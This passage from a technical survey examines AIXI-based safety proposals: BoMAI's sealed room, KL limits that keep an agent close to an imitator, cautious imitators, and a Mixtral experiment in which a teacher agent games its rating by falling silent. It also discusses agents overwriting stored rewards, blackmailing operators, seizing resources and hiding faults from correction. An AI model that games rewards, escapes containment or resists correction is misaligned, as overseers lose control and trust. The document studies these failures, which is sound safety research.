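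This case also differs from the original tampering argument in a way that favours the critic. When AIXI covers the camera, it can learn from the reward it receives which hypothesis is true. An assistant doesn't receive the shared reward as a percept, so it can't learn this from the photograph alone. Suppose honest work is worth 0.89 under both hypotheses, and the photograph is worth 1 if the farmer cares about the recording and 0.1 if he cares about the field. The assistant then tampers only if it gives the recording hypothesis a probability above 88 per cent. With a prior based on program length, and no other evidence, that hypothesis would have to be about 3 bits shorter than the intended one.

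The farmer's reaction may provide such evidence. If he sees the photograph and takes it down, that is strong evidence that he didn't want it there. But he has to notice it first, and the assistant has to interpret his reaction correctly.

The critic's broader complaint is that the reward in AIXI's formula never had to signal what anyone wants, so it is unsurprising that the agent ignores what people mean by it. The critic asks instead for a demonstration in which a sequence of agents gets steadily better at assistance games until one suddenly stops responding to what people are trying to tell it.

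## Limiting the agent by short episodes or by closeness to human behaviour

A designer who can't say what the agent should value may still be able to limit what it can gain by doing harm. Boxed Myopic AI, or BoMAI, maximises only the reward it gets before someone opens a door, which ends the episode. A KL-limited agent also maximises reward, but it has to stay close to a prediction of what people would do.

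### A sealed room and a short horizon

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes putting the agent's computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent acts by printing text on a screen. The operator reads it, types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of these cycles, and the agent maximises the total reward of the current episode only.

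If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining cycle. The next episode starts only when an operator is inside and the door is locked again.

Suppose a BoMAI episode lasts 100 cycles and the agent earns 0.89 per cycle by helping the operator plan next month's pumping, for a total of 89. If it persuades the operator after 40 cycles to go out and seize the river for it, its total is only 35.6, and nothing that happens on the river afterwards can change that. AIXI would weigh this loss against the reward it could collect for the rest of its life, but BoMAI has no reward after the episode to consider.

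The argument holds only if the room is actually sealed. The design puts a glass box inside two nested concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum between each box and the next and a metal cage around the outside. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. Cohen and colleagues even consider whether the operator could signal to the outside by blocking neutrinos. They think a nation or a large company could afford such a room.

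BoMAI also differs from AIXI in how it plans and explores. At the start of each episode, it picks the single most probable hypothesis about its environment and plans as if that hypothesis were true. A human mentor, who is not the operator, takes over for some whole episodes, with probability

$$p = \min\{1,\ \eta \times \text{expected information gain}\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant that the designer chooses. With $\eta = 2$, an agent that expects to gain 0.1 units of information from watching the mentor hands over the episode 20 per cent of the time. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much per episode as the mentor would, and that the squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum. The mentor may therefore keep getting calls forever, but they become rarer.

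### Why the agent might still look outside

The rewards for an episode are fixed when the door opens, but they are stored in a computer, where someone could later change them. As with the display and the camera, at least two hypotheses fit a history without tampering. The reward could be the number that the operator entered, or the number that a certain memory cell ends up holding. An agent that believes the second hypothesis has a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later overwrites the cell.

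Unlike AIXI, BoMAI won't run an experiment to find out which hypothesis is true, since it plans with one hypothesis and leaves exploration to the mentor. If the memory hypothesis is even slightly more probable, BoMAI acts on it alone, without averaging it with the other.

Cohen and colleagues change the prior so that the memory hypothesis gets less weight. Each program alternates between two phases. During an episode, it reads actions from the agent and outputs percepts, but can use only a work tape of $\ell$ cells. Between episodes, it has unlimited memory but can't output anything. A program's weight is proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$ times a factor that depends on the program itself, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1.

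A program for the operator hypothesis only needs to track the room during an episode. After the episode, when memory is not limited, it can work out what happened on the river. A program for the memory hypothesis has to predict what will happen outside before it can output the reward, so that prediction must fit on the small tape.

Suppose the memory hypothesis would otherwise lead by 30 bits, or about a billion to one. If it needs 100 more cells than the operator hypothesis, any $\beta$ below about 0.81 puts it behind. If it needs only one more cell, $\beta$ has to be below about one in a billion.

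### The theorem and its main assumption

Cohen and colleagues call a hypothesis benign if the reward it predicts corresponds to something in the real world that the agent's actions during the episode can't affect by way of the outside world. The operator's entry qualifies, and the later content of the memory cell doesn't. They prove that

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\big[\text{from some episode on, the leading hypothesis is always benign}\big] = 1.$$

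The proof has three steps:

1. The leading hypothesis eventually predicts the consequences of the agent's actual behaviour almost perfectly.
2. If $\beta$ is small enough, the leading hypothesis very probably ends up using no more memory than the true environment.
3. By assumption, every hypothesis that predicts this well without being benign uses more memory than the true environment, so it can't be the leader.

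For step 2, suppose the true environment starts with 1,000 times the combined weight of all the hypotheses that need more memory. The chance that any of them keeps returning to the lead forever is then less than one in 1,000. But reaching that ratio can require a very severe penalty. If the true environment's program has a weight of $2^{-1000}$ before the penalty, and the other programs need as little as one extra cell, $\beta$ has to be about $2^{-1010}$. This is a worst case, because it counts every program that needs more memory, including those that the first few percepts would rule out.

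Such a penalty also affects learning. The proven bound on the sum of the mentor's squared probabilities is inversely proportional to the starting weight of the true environment. At a mild $\beta$ of 1/2, an environment that needs 1,000 cells starts with a weight below $2^{-1000}$, so the bound is finite but too large to be a useful estimate of how much of the mentor's time the agent will need. A smaller $\beta$ makes the limit safer but increases this bound.

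Most of the argument depends on the Space Requirements Assumption in step 3. Modelling the room and the river plausibly takes more memory than modelling the room alone. As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues used a public leaderboard of programs that learn simple control tasks. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest neural network, measured by its widest layer, among the programs with above-median scores. The widths tended to grow with the number of values needed to describe the task's state, from 20 units for two values to 400 and 1,600 units for tasks with 24.

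This measure is rough, since the tasks in the last two figures have states of the same size but their networks differ by a factor of four. The networks also had to choose good actions, which isn't the same as modelling an environment. Cohen and colleagues don't claim to have settled the matter, and they suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, which is closer to what the assumption requires. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) specifies the prior completely but keeps the assumption, with the same evidence for it.

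The penalty also applies only to memory used during an episode. A program can simulate an entire civilisation between episodes without being penalised, so the penalty seems to offer little protection against the simulated agents in the malign prior argument.

### Before the limit, and inside the room

The theorem guarantees nothing about any particular episode. A single early episode in which the memory hypothesis is the leading one could cause a disaster if the agent already understands the outside world well.

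Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal reply. They expect the agent to learn quickly that opening the door ends its reward, and the mentor can demonstrate this on purpose. An agent that never sees the outside world directly should take much longer to learn enough about it to make elaborate plans for acting there. The agent will probably learn about the door first, though an operator who types in long documents about the world could change that order.

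In the forum discussion *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a commenter asks whether BoMAI stays useful relative to the computation it uses. If it becomes safe in the limit only because it also becomes hopelessly inefficient, the safety result would have little bearing on a system that someone would want to run. The reply is that inefficiency isn't what makes BoMAI benign, but this too rests on informal claims. Nobody can test it by running BoMAI, because BoMAI has to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives.

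Even with a benign hypothesis, BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing rather than honest, because the operator rewards answers that seem right. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people can discover a bad answer later and try again. For example, the operators could spend the next episode asking for the best argument against a proposal, and so become better judges in the episode after that.

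The 2021 paper adds two variants. In one, two agents in the same room argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens early. In the other, the agent raises its score by improving the operator's forecasts. Each episode ends with a description, not written by the agent, of a possible event. The operator states a probability $c$ that the event will happen, and the score is $\ln c$ if it does and $\ln(1-c)$ if it doesn't. If the agent's explanations raise the operator's forecast from 0.5 to 0.9 for an event that does happen, the score rises from −0.69 to −0.11.

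Blackmail is a more serious worry. The agent could threaten damage outside the room unless the operator enters high rewards, and it would have no reason to call off the threat later. Cohen and colleagues answer that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing when he leaves. That works if he knows which of his actions would carry out the threat, but he may not know if, for example, he takes home a pumping plan with a hidden flaw.

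The agent also still gives no weight to the farmer's interests. An unambitious agent has no use for his water, but it will propose a plan that dries out his field if that plan impresses the operator most.

### Staying close to a predictor of people

The other restriction lets the agent act in the open but compares its behaviour with a base policy, usually a model trained to predict what people do. The designer limits how far the agent may depart from it, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

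$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}.$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$, and $\beta(a)$ is now its probability under the base policy. The natural logarithm gives the sum in nats. If the agent takes one action $a$ with certainty, the sum reduces to $\ln(1/\beta(a))$.

| Probability under the base policy | Cost of making the action certain |
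|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.7 nats |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 nats |
| 1 in 22,000 | 10 nats |
| 1 in 485 million | 20 nats |
| 0 | No budget is enough |

Raising the probability of the one-in-a-thousand action only to 1/2 gives a KL divergence of about 2.8 nats. Over a lifetime, the total divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. A designer can cap this total or subtract it from the agent's reward, as developers did when training ChatGPT.

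KL has an advantage over some other measures, such as total variation, because a finite KL budget rules out any act that the base policy would never commit. Total variation is the largest difference in the probability of any event, so a limit of 0.01 on it would let the agent commit such an act with a probability of 1 per cent.

Keeping the agent close to a base policy protects people only if that policy rules out what they would rule out. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a good predictor of human behaviour doesn't. Suppose the pump's human operator would never open the old sluice, but a model trained on his behaviour gives this a probability of 0.001. The model is still an excellent predictor, since the divergence from the operator to the model is only 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from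 it, and so stays within the limit. Yet the agent's divergence from the operator is infinite, because it sometimes opens the sluice and he never would.

### Why the imitator can't rule out simple acts

A Bayesian imitator averages over many hypotheses about the person it copies. In a new situation, it has no record of how that person responds, so it assigns some probability to many things the person would never do. A universal prior gives more of this probability to simple behaviour. A reward maximiser can then choose, from all the behaviour to which the imitator assigns some probability, whatever yields the most reward.

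Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened, such as the river freezing over. For every hypothesis about the operator, there is another that agrees with it until $E$ happens, then searches for a policy that earns nearly the highest reward and predicts that the operator will follow it. The second hypothesis is a program $\Delta$ bits longer than the first. The extra bits encode a description of $E$, the reward function, the search procedure, and a number that determines when the search stops.

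Until the river freezes, both hypotheses predict the same actions, so data about the operator cannot change their relative weight. When the ice arrives, the imitator therefore still assigns a probability of at least $2^{-\Delta}$ to the reward-maximising policy. An agent that adopts this policy diverges from the imitator by at most $\Delta \ln 2$ nats. (The published bound is slightly looser.) The pessimistic agent with a mentor avoids new events because of a similar hypothesis that it can never refute, but here the unrefuted hypothesis permits the behaviour that the designer wanted to prevent.

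The agent incurs this penalty only once. As the agent follows the new policy, the imitator assigns increasing probability to the agent continuing to do so, and later actions therefore add little to the penalty. At $\Delta = 20$ bits, the total is 13.9 nats, an average of 0.000014 nats per action over a million actions.

Twenty bits is surely too few for a program that searches over policies. If $\Delta$ is 1,000, the bound is 693 nats, so the theorem doesn't show that an agent with a budget of 20 nats could misbehave in this way. A limit of 0.01 nats per action looks small, but it adds up to 693 nats after about 69,000 actions. A long-lived agent could leave its budget unused and then use all of it after one new event.

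More training data hardly helps. The theorem's argument still holds, and the only change is that simple events get used up, so the next new one may take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They illustrate this by comparing the simplest unprecedented event of your last month with that of your second month of life. The new event can be as ordinary as "Cycle number $2^{30}$ has arrived", which has a short description and will be new when it happens.

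The claim that the near-optimal policy is harmful depends on the earlier arguments that an agent with nearly the highest possible reward has probably taken control of the source of its reward. The theorem doesn't establish harm by itself, since it would permit honest pumping if that earned close to the maximum.

### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this with Mixtral, an open language model. A copy of Mixtral played a student in a conversation, and the agent played the teacher. After each student reply, another model rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this rating as its reward. The base policy was also Mixtral. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, the short pieces of text that the model reads and writes.

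The agent's design kept it within a budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the rating model scored the empty reply as neutral, which earned 0.5. Suppose an ordinary exchange takes 32 tokens and a silent one takes 8. Then 256 tokens fit eight ordinary exchanges, which earn at most 8, even if every reply is delighted, or 32 silent ones, which earn 16. The agent also learned to use single instead of double line spacing, which made room for more empty replies.

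The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, much as the theorem's imitator comes to assign a high probability to the new policy. With 10 nats, the agent also shifted toward silence but couldn't keep the conversation empty throughout. When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, empty replies were about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though the agent used fewer nats per token on average.

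GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations:

| Comparison | Which teacher was better | Which was more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% to 11.3% | Mixtral, 96.0% to 4.0% |
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% to 15.3% | Mixtral, 71.0% to 29.0% |
| The 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 10-nat, 82.3% to 17.7% | 10-nat, 85.7% to 14.3% |

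A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the model does only once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the real conversations in Mixtral's training data contains a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. Their guess is reasonable, though they didn't count. If it is right, the agent's behaviour was further from people's behaviour than from the model's imitation of it.

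The experiment supports the claim that a small budget can redirect a predictor into simple behaviour that its human sources would rarely show. As Cohen and colleagues point out, it doesn't test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple. Silence is simple for reasons that have little to do with this reward. Mixtral also isn't an explicit Bayesian mixture. The sample is small, with three agents given 20 nats and four given 10, one of which the researchers discarded because it had learned too little. The conference version, by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), still describes the systems of the time as too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

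In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a commenter suggests applying the penalty at several scales, for example to a summary of the conversation as well as to each token. A summary such as "neither of them said anything" might look odd even when each further silence looks normal. The commenter notes that the assumption that such summaries get low probabilities would need testing.

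Another approach makes the agent itself wary of novelty. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, have the agent believe that rewards as low as a large negative number $-L$ are possible, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. With $L = 100$, an agent that safely earns 0.89 would reject a new scheme that would otherwise earn 1 if it saw more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of getting −100.

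### An imitator that asks for help

Because the imitator averages its hypotheses' predictions, it gives some probability to acts that the person would never choose. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) replace the average with a minimum. Their imitator considers only its leading hypotheses about the person, whom they call the demonstrator. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

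A hypothesis counts as leading if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. Suppose the imitator has three hypotheses about the pump's operator:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Pump | Close the gate | Cover the gauge | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | |
| **Average** | | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0 |
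| **Minimum at $\alpha = 0.2$ (A and B)** | | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **Minimum at $\alpha = 0.05$ (all three)** | | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

If the base policy is the average, a KL-limited agent needs a budget of 3.9 nats to cover the gauge with probability 1. If the base policy is either minimum, no budget is large enough.

This works as long as the true hypothesis is among the leaders, because the minimum can then never be higher than the probability the true hypothesis assigns. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true hypothesis stays among the leaders forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is its starting weight. If $w$ is 0.01 and $\alpha$ is 0.0001, this is 99 per cent. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues add that, when the true hypothesis is among the leaders, any agent that stays within a given KL budget of the cautious imitator also stays within that budget of the real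 person. They describe this as a change from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

Earlier theory of imitation assumed that the learner could start again after a failure, like a driver who gets a new car after every crash. This imitator has only one life and learns as it goes. The probability of asking for help goes to zero, and the expected sum of its cubes is at most

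$$|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions.

The imitator did far better than this in a small simulation. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by choosing yes or no for each of four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, she says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the imitator has about half a million hypotheses about her. A client quits once the recommendations are at least 100 times more likely to have come from someone with different probabilities than from her.

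In 20 runs of 32,768 cycles each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. Three cycles in eight call for a recommendation, and the imitator asked for help in about 4 per cent of those cycles. The theorem's bound for this example is above $10^{50}$ if all the hypotheses start with equal weight.

The general safety theorem is similarly loose. It bounds the probability that the imitator causes a bad event, and the bound shrinks as the demonstrator becomes less likely to cause that event. With three actions, 1,000 cycles and the values of $w$ and $\alpha$ above, the bound drops below 1 only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is below roughly $e^{-19{,}000{,}000}$. In practice, the theorem is useful only for events the demonstrator would never cause, since the bound is uninformative even for those he might cause once in a million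 years. The theorem also requires the world to respond to an action in the same way whether the demonstrator or the imitator chose it.

As with the pessimistic agent, a period of pure observation can raise $w$. If half of the remaining weight is on hypotheses that wrongly predict the next action, observing that action doubles the weight of the truth. Twenty such observations raise it from one in a million to about even odds. If the wrong hypotheses fail only one at a time, observation helps very little.

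The true hypothesis has to be in the set, and no program is likely to match a person exactly. Cohen and colleagues think a close approximation might be good enough but leave this open. They also have no general method for estimating $w$, which the designer needs to choose $\alpha$.

An agent built on this imitator can also be left with no permitted action. If the leading hypotheses disagree completely, every action has probability zero, and the agent has to wait for a person. This is most likely in new situations, which may be where people most want a capable machine's help. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues accept that staying close to human behaviour limits how far the agent can surpass people. They hope it can still be decently superhuman without being catastrophic.

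Cohen, Bengio and colleagues couldn't test the combination because nobody knew how to approximate the cautious imitator efficiently. Training several models and taking the minimum of their predictions might be a start, but models with similar training may all miss the same possibility. Where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to rely on such a group of models unless there is a strong argument that it covers every plausible hypothesis.

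## How far the results apply to systems that can be built

Nobody can run AIXI, so a theorem about it applies to a real machine only if the machine resembles AIXI in the respects the theorem depends on. AIXI Labs, which announced its launch in July 2026, predicts in its founding statement that reinforcement learning agents with long horizons that never stop learning will "converge towards some version of AIXI" as they become more powerful, but acknowledges that this claim needs more rigorous support. The questions it leaves open include how agents that are part of the world reason about themselves as they improve, and how limits on computing power and model size affect the preference for simple programs.

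A commenter under the announcement splits the prediction into two claims. The commenter finds it plausible that one can *define* a sequence of agents that approaches AIXI, but sees little reason to believe that AI systems trained by today's popular methods form such a sequence. AIXI Labs has a fallback position that doesn't depend on either claim. Cole Wyeth, who works there, provisionally holds only that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to capture the problems of aligning a superintelligence. That would justify studying AIXI, but we couldn't infer from it which of those problems a particular machine has.

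Wyeth (2026), in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, argues part by part that modern AI systems resemble AIXI, which combines a predictor, a planner and a reward. A modern system starts as a network that learns to predict text. Developers can read its probabilities but understand little of what happens inside it. They then train it with rewards, and they want it to handle increasingly long tasks. The planner matches least well, because this training produces behaviour without revealing any explicit plan. Wyeth warns that his career may bias him in AIXI's favour.

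### Approximations that a computer can run

AIXI*tl* is far too slow to use, but Monte Carlo AIXI, which Veness and colleagues published in 2011, runs on an ordinary computer. Kim and Lee explain that it replaces the universal mixture with context tree weighting, which predicts the next bit from the bits just before it, averaging over every context length up to a maximum. The agent also samples possible futures instead of planning exactly. In Kim and Lee's tests, it used at most 96 bits of context and 200 simulated futures per decision. The tasks were rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, poker with three cards, and finding a goal on a 4 by 4 grid.

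This agent is as indifferent to others' goals as AIXI, but its hypotheses are much too small to contain a civilisation that wants to influence its forecasts. It also has no model of where its reward comes from, so it would learn that covering a camera increases its reward only if it happened to cover one.

Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, predicts only its returns. For each action, it estimates the discounted reward of the next $H$ cycles, rounded down to one of $M$ levels. It takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's value eventually comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, provided its hypotheses include the true distribution of its returns.

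For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the theorem requires predictions 917 cycles ahead, 10,000 levels of return and at most one random choice per 10,000 cycles. The tested version of AIQI looked 2 to 12 cycles ahead and used 9 or 13 levels, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The random choices can also be dangerous. At that rate, if one of four available actions is fatal, AIQI will take it about once in 40,000 cycles, even if it correctly predicts the result.

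AIQI and AIXI can also learn different things from someone else's behaviour. Suppose the river has three gates. Opening all three gives a reward of 1, opening the first but not both of the others gives 0, and leaving the first shut gives 0.2. In the operators' logs, people who opened the first gate went on to open the others only 10 per cent of the time. AIQI learns from these logs that opening the first gate is worth about 0.1, ignoring discounting, so it leaves the gate shut when it takes over. AIXI learns how the gates work and opens all three. Kim and Lee use a similar example to prove that AIQI can fail to learn the best policy from another policy's history where AIXI would succeed. The phrase "some version of AIXI" therefore covers agents that may act quite differently on the same evidence.

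In the discussion of its launch, AIXI Labs mentions a possible hybrid called MC-AIXI-LLM, in which a language model would supply parts of a Monte Carlo AIXI. It mainly plans to study safety measures on variants of AIXI and then transfer them to agents built on language models. It says it will not advocate training language models to be more like AIXI.

### Networks that learn to imitate the mixture

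Another approach is to train a network to make the same predictions as a universal mixture. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict data they had generated by running programs on universal machines.

A small example shows why this can work. Suppose half the training sequences come from a program that prints only ones, and half come from a fair coin. After three ones, Bayes' rule gives the first source a probability of 8/9, so the next symbol is a one with probability 17/18. A network that minimises its average prediction loss must also output 17/18, even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it. If the sequences come from all programs, with more from shorter ones, the best possible network is a universal mixture.

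Real networks fall short of the best possible one. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider a network whose total expected loss exceeds the mixture's by at most $\eta$ bits. Its extra squared error is at most $0.69\eta$ when averaged over environments according to the prior, but can be of order $\eta/w$ in a single environment with prior weight $w$.

Their proof puts the errors where they hardly affect the average. Suppose an opening sequence has a probability of one in a million under the mixture. If the network's next 10,000 predictions after that opening are coin tosses, its expected loss rises by at most 0.01 bits. But in an environment that always begins this way, all 10,000 predictions are useless. Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft their proofs, which they say they checked.

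The choice of universal machine also matters more for an approximate predictor than for the exact mixture. If program lengths on two machines differ by up to $c$ bits, Li and Teng's bound for a network trained with one machine and tested with the other contains the term $4^c\eta$, where $\eta$ is the approximation error. At $c = 10$, the factor $4^c$ is about a million.

Developers can protect a rare family of environments by giving it a larger share of the training data. The bound then depends on that share, not on how rare the family was originally. This helps only with situations developers have thought of, whereas the pessimistic agent's safety theorem relies on hypotheses about disasters that nobody has described. A low average loss on ordinary data doesn't show that a network has given those hypotheses the right weight.

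### Do ordinary networks prefer short programs?

Most developers train networks on text and images, not on the output of random programs. The argument that these networks also favour simple programs starts from the fact that learning without any bias is impossible. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) considers functions that map each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. About 288 quintillion of these functions satisfy $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$, and equal numbers of them give each possible value of $f(0)$. A learner that confidently predicts that $f(0)=0$ must have preferred some functions before seeing these three values. Past experience can't fully explain the preference, since the same counting argument applies to learning from past problems.

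Networks do generalise well, so they must have a useful bias. It doesn't follow that the bias is toward short programs. The direct evidence that Ebtekar and colleagues review concerns related kinds of simplicity:

- Buzaglo and colleagues proved that functions a narrow network can compute take up a disproportionate share of a wide network's possible settings. A random search for settings that fit the data is therefore more likely to find one of these functions.
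- Jacot linked the size of a certain kind of network's parameters to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. It isn't clear that practical training keeps this measure of size small.

Ebtekar and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether the bias extends to all short programs and what it implies for practical training methods. *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* reports that networks whose weights take only two values become simpler as they learn. But training doesn't always find a simple solution, even when the objective favours one. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw and colleagues (2026) designed such an objective for an algorithmic task. The simple solution it favoured generalised well, but standard optimisers starting from random settings didn't find it.

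What counts as a short program also depends on the learner, because Ebtekar and colleagues measure program length relative to everything the learner can already look up. "Text of *Hamlet*" is a complete description of the play for someone who has memorised it, while anyone else needs the whole text.

Training on text could make reward tampering easier for an agent to consider. In the earlier example, an AIXI with $\gamma = 0.999$ tested the camera hypothesis only if it was at most 6 bits longer than the display hypothesis. A network trained on a lot of text about cameras, scoring software and people who cheat on tests may need very few extra bits to describe "the reward is whatever the scorer records". The same training could also shorten the description of what its designers intended, so we can't tell from this alone which hypothesis gains more.

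Genewein and colleagues think arguments of this kind support the view that pretraining is a limited form of universal compression, but call them "neither complete nor conclusive". They also point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison for a trained model is an AIXI that has already seen the same training data.

### Does a trained system pursue its reward?

AIXI pursues reward by definition, but a trained network need not. During training, a high reward changes the network's parameters to make it more likely to repeat what it did. Alex Turner objects that "reward is not the optimization target". A network rewarded according to gauge readings might learn to aim for full tanks, or just to run the pump whenever the water looks low, and in neither case would it need to care about the gauge.

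Wyeth replies that developers reward these systems across a very wide range of tasks, and that getting reward is the one thing all this training has in common. He expects future systems to keep learning during tasks that last for weeks. Such a system would receive many updates, could probably tell from them how well it was doing, and might see its rewards directly. He thinks a system trained like this would have much the same target as AIXI.

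He also describes three ways in which the system might pursue something else:

1. Developers might stop using rewards to update it after release, so that whatever it pursued in training no longer makes sense.
2. It might reflect on its own nature, stop caring about reward, and keep earning it only until it had a chance to act on its new goal.
3. It might have pursued a substitute for reward all along, and the two might come apart when circumstances change, for example at the start of a new year.

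Recent discussions with Michael Cohen have made Wyeth less worried about the last two. He questions why a change of date would break a system's goal but not its abilities. A system that generalises well enough to be dangerous might also generalise its intended goal correctly.

This argument works well against strange goals such as "seek reward until 2027, then flood the valley", which take a longer program than "seek reward". It is weaker against simple substitutes. "Keep the tank full" may be as short as "get high readings", and the two agree as long as the gauge is accurate. Abilities and goals also get different feedback. If the system is wrong about how pumps work, the pump fails and the system can learn from that, but if it has the substitute goal, its rewards look exactly as they should. Wyeth says he is still confused about parts of the problem.

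A system could be unsafe whichever side of the dispute is right. One that wants full tanks has little reason to tamper with the gauge, but it may still drain the farmer's field. Wyeth regards both outcomes as dangerous by default.

### Other differences and the replies to them

**AIXI's goal is fixed in advance.** A commenter on the essay objects that AIXI is "blind to inner alignment", the problem of making a trained system pursue the goal its training was meant to give it. Wyeth replies that AIXI does have to learn where its reward comes from, and that a bad enough prior can keep it wrong about this forever. Suppose an AIXI is convinced that it will never be rewarded again unless it floods the valley every spring. To an observer, it would seem to want floods, but it still wants reward, so evidence could change its behaviour if it ever saw any. Wyeth grants that the distinction between goals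 and beliefs can be fragile.

**Practitioners use reward to signal what they want.** The commenter on AIXI Labs says developers have settled on pretraining followed by short episodes, with a fairly secure reward channel. Short episodes are easy to judge, and pretraining on shared data may make it easier to predict how a system will generalise. Developers can change a reward that produces the wrong behaviour. The commenter expects them to move to longer tasks only if the reward still conveys what they want.

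AIXI Labs also treats reward as a means of teaching. It describes its central question as how to teach an agent to act fairly independently without corrupting the teaching process. So the two sides disagree more about whether a capable system would stay open to correction than about what reward is for. Developers can fix only the faults they notice, and a system that expects correction has a reason to hide its faults if correction would deprive it of something it wants. But the commenter is right that an agent with a fixed reward and an unlimited horizon is a poor model of a process in which people keep revising both.

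**Real systems are limited and are part of the world.** Wyeth answers that objections about embeddedness, such as the anvil problem, may matter less while progress is gradual. Self-improvement so far looks like faster software engineering, not an agent rewriting its own code from first principles. AIXI Labs adds that theories restricted to provably efficient algorithms are no better, because they usually leave out traps, which are essential to the safety problem. This argument gives a reason to keep studying AIXI, but it doesn't show how a limited system will behave. Genewein and colleagues note that today's models are clearly weak at continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning, all of which AIXI does perfectly by definition.

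Wyeth accepts that statements about AIXI will hold for real systems only in the limit, if at all. He therefore hopes to transfer only results that survive large constant factors, and he doubts that a guarantee of exactly the right values would. He also admits in AIXI Labs that his earlier model of what language models couldn't do has mostly failed to predict their progress, so his forecasts also call for caution.

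### What it means when a system raises its score without doing the task

Systems that people have built do sometimes get a high score in ways nobody intended. In the experiment by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, the language model playing a teacher learned to say nothing because empty replies raised its total rating. There are at least three explanations:

| Explanation | If silence stopped paying, and someone told the agent so |
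|---|---|
| The agent wants a high rating | It would start talking at once |
| Training strengthened a habit of silence | It would stay silent until further training changed the habit |
| The agent wants something that went with the rating, such as short exchanges | It would stay silent as long as that served its goal |

All three predict the silence the researchers saw. The test in the table could distinguish a desire for the rating from the other two, but only if the agent understood and believed the announcement. A system that merely follows instructions might also start talking when told that silence is no longer rewarded, so the test would need a version in which the instructions and the rating conflict.

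The argument about securing the reward signal applies only if the agent wants the rating. An agent that just has a habit of staying silent has no reason to seize the computer that runs the rating model. It is still a useless teacher, and a habit of deleting files or deceiving students would do harm even if the agent had no further aim.

### What each result requires

The earlier results don't all depend on the same features of AIXI:

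| Requirement | Results that depend on it |
|---|---|
| The agent chooses by expected reward, whatever its beliefs | Indifference to others' goals; cooperation only while it pays; protecting a reward signal it already controls |
| The learner has a broad prior, whatever its goal | Several explanations of the reward that fit equally well; influence from simulated agents; an imitator that gives some probability to acts the person would never commit |
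| The learner updates exactly by Bayes' rule and its hypotheses include the truth | Forecasts that converge on the agent's own path; play that approaches equilibrium; the guarantees for the pessimistic agent, BoMAI and the cautious imitator |

The results in the first row apply to Monte Carlo AIXI as fully as to AIXI. Whether they apply to a trained network depends on how the dispute about reward is resolved. The argument that an agent will take resources is more robust, since it works for most goals and requires only a capable agent that pursues one of them.

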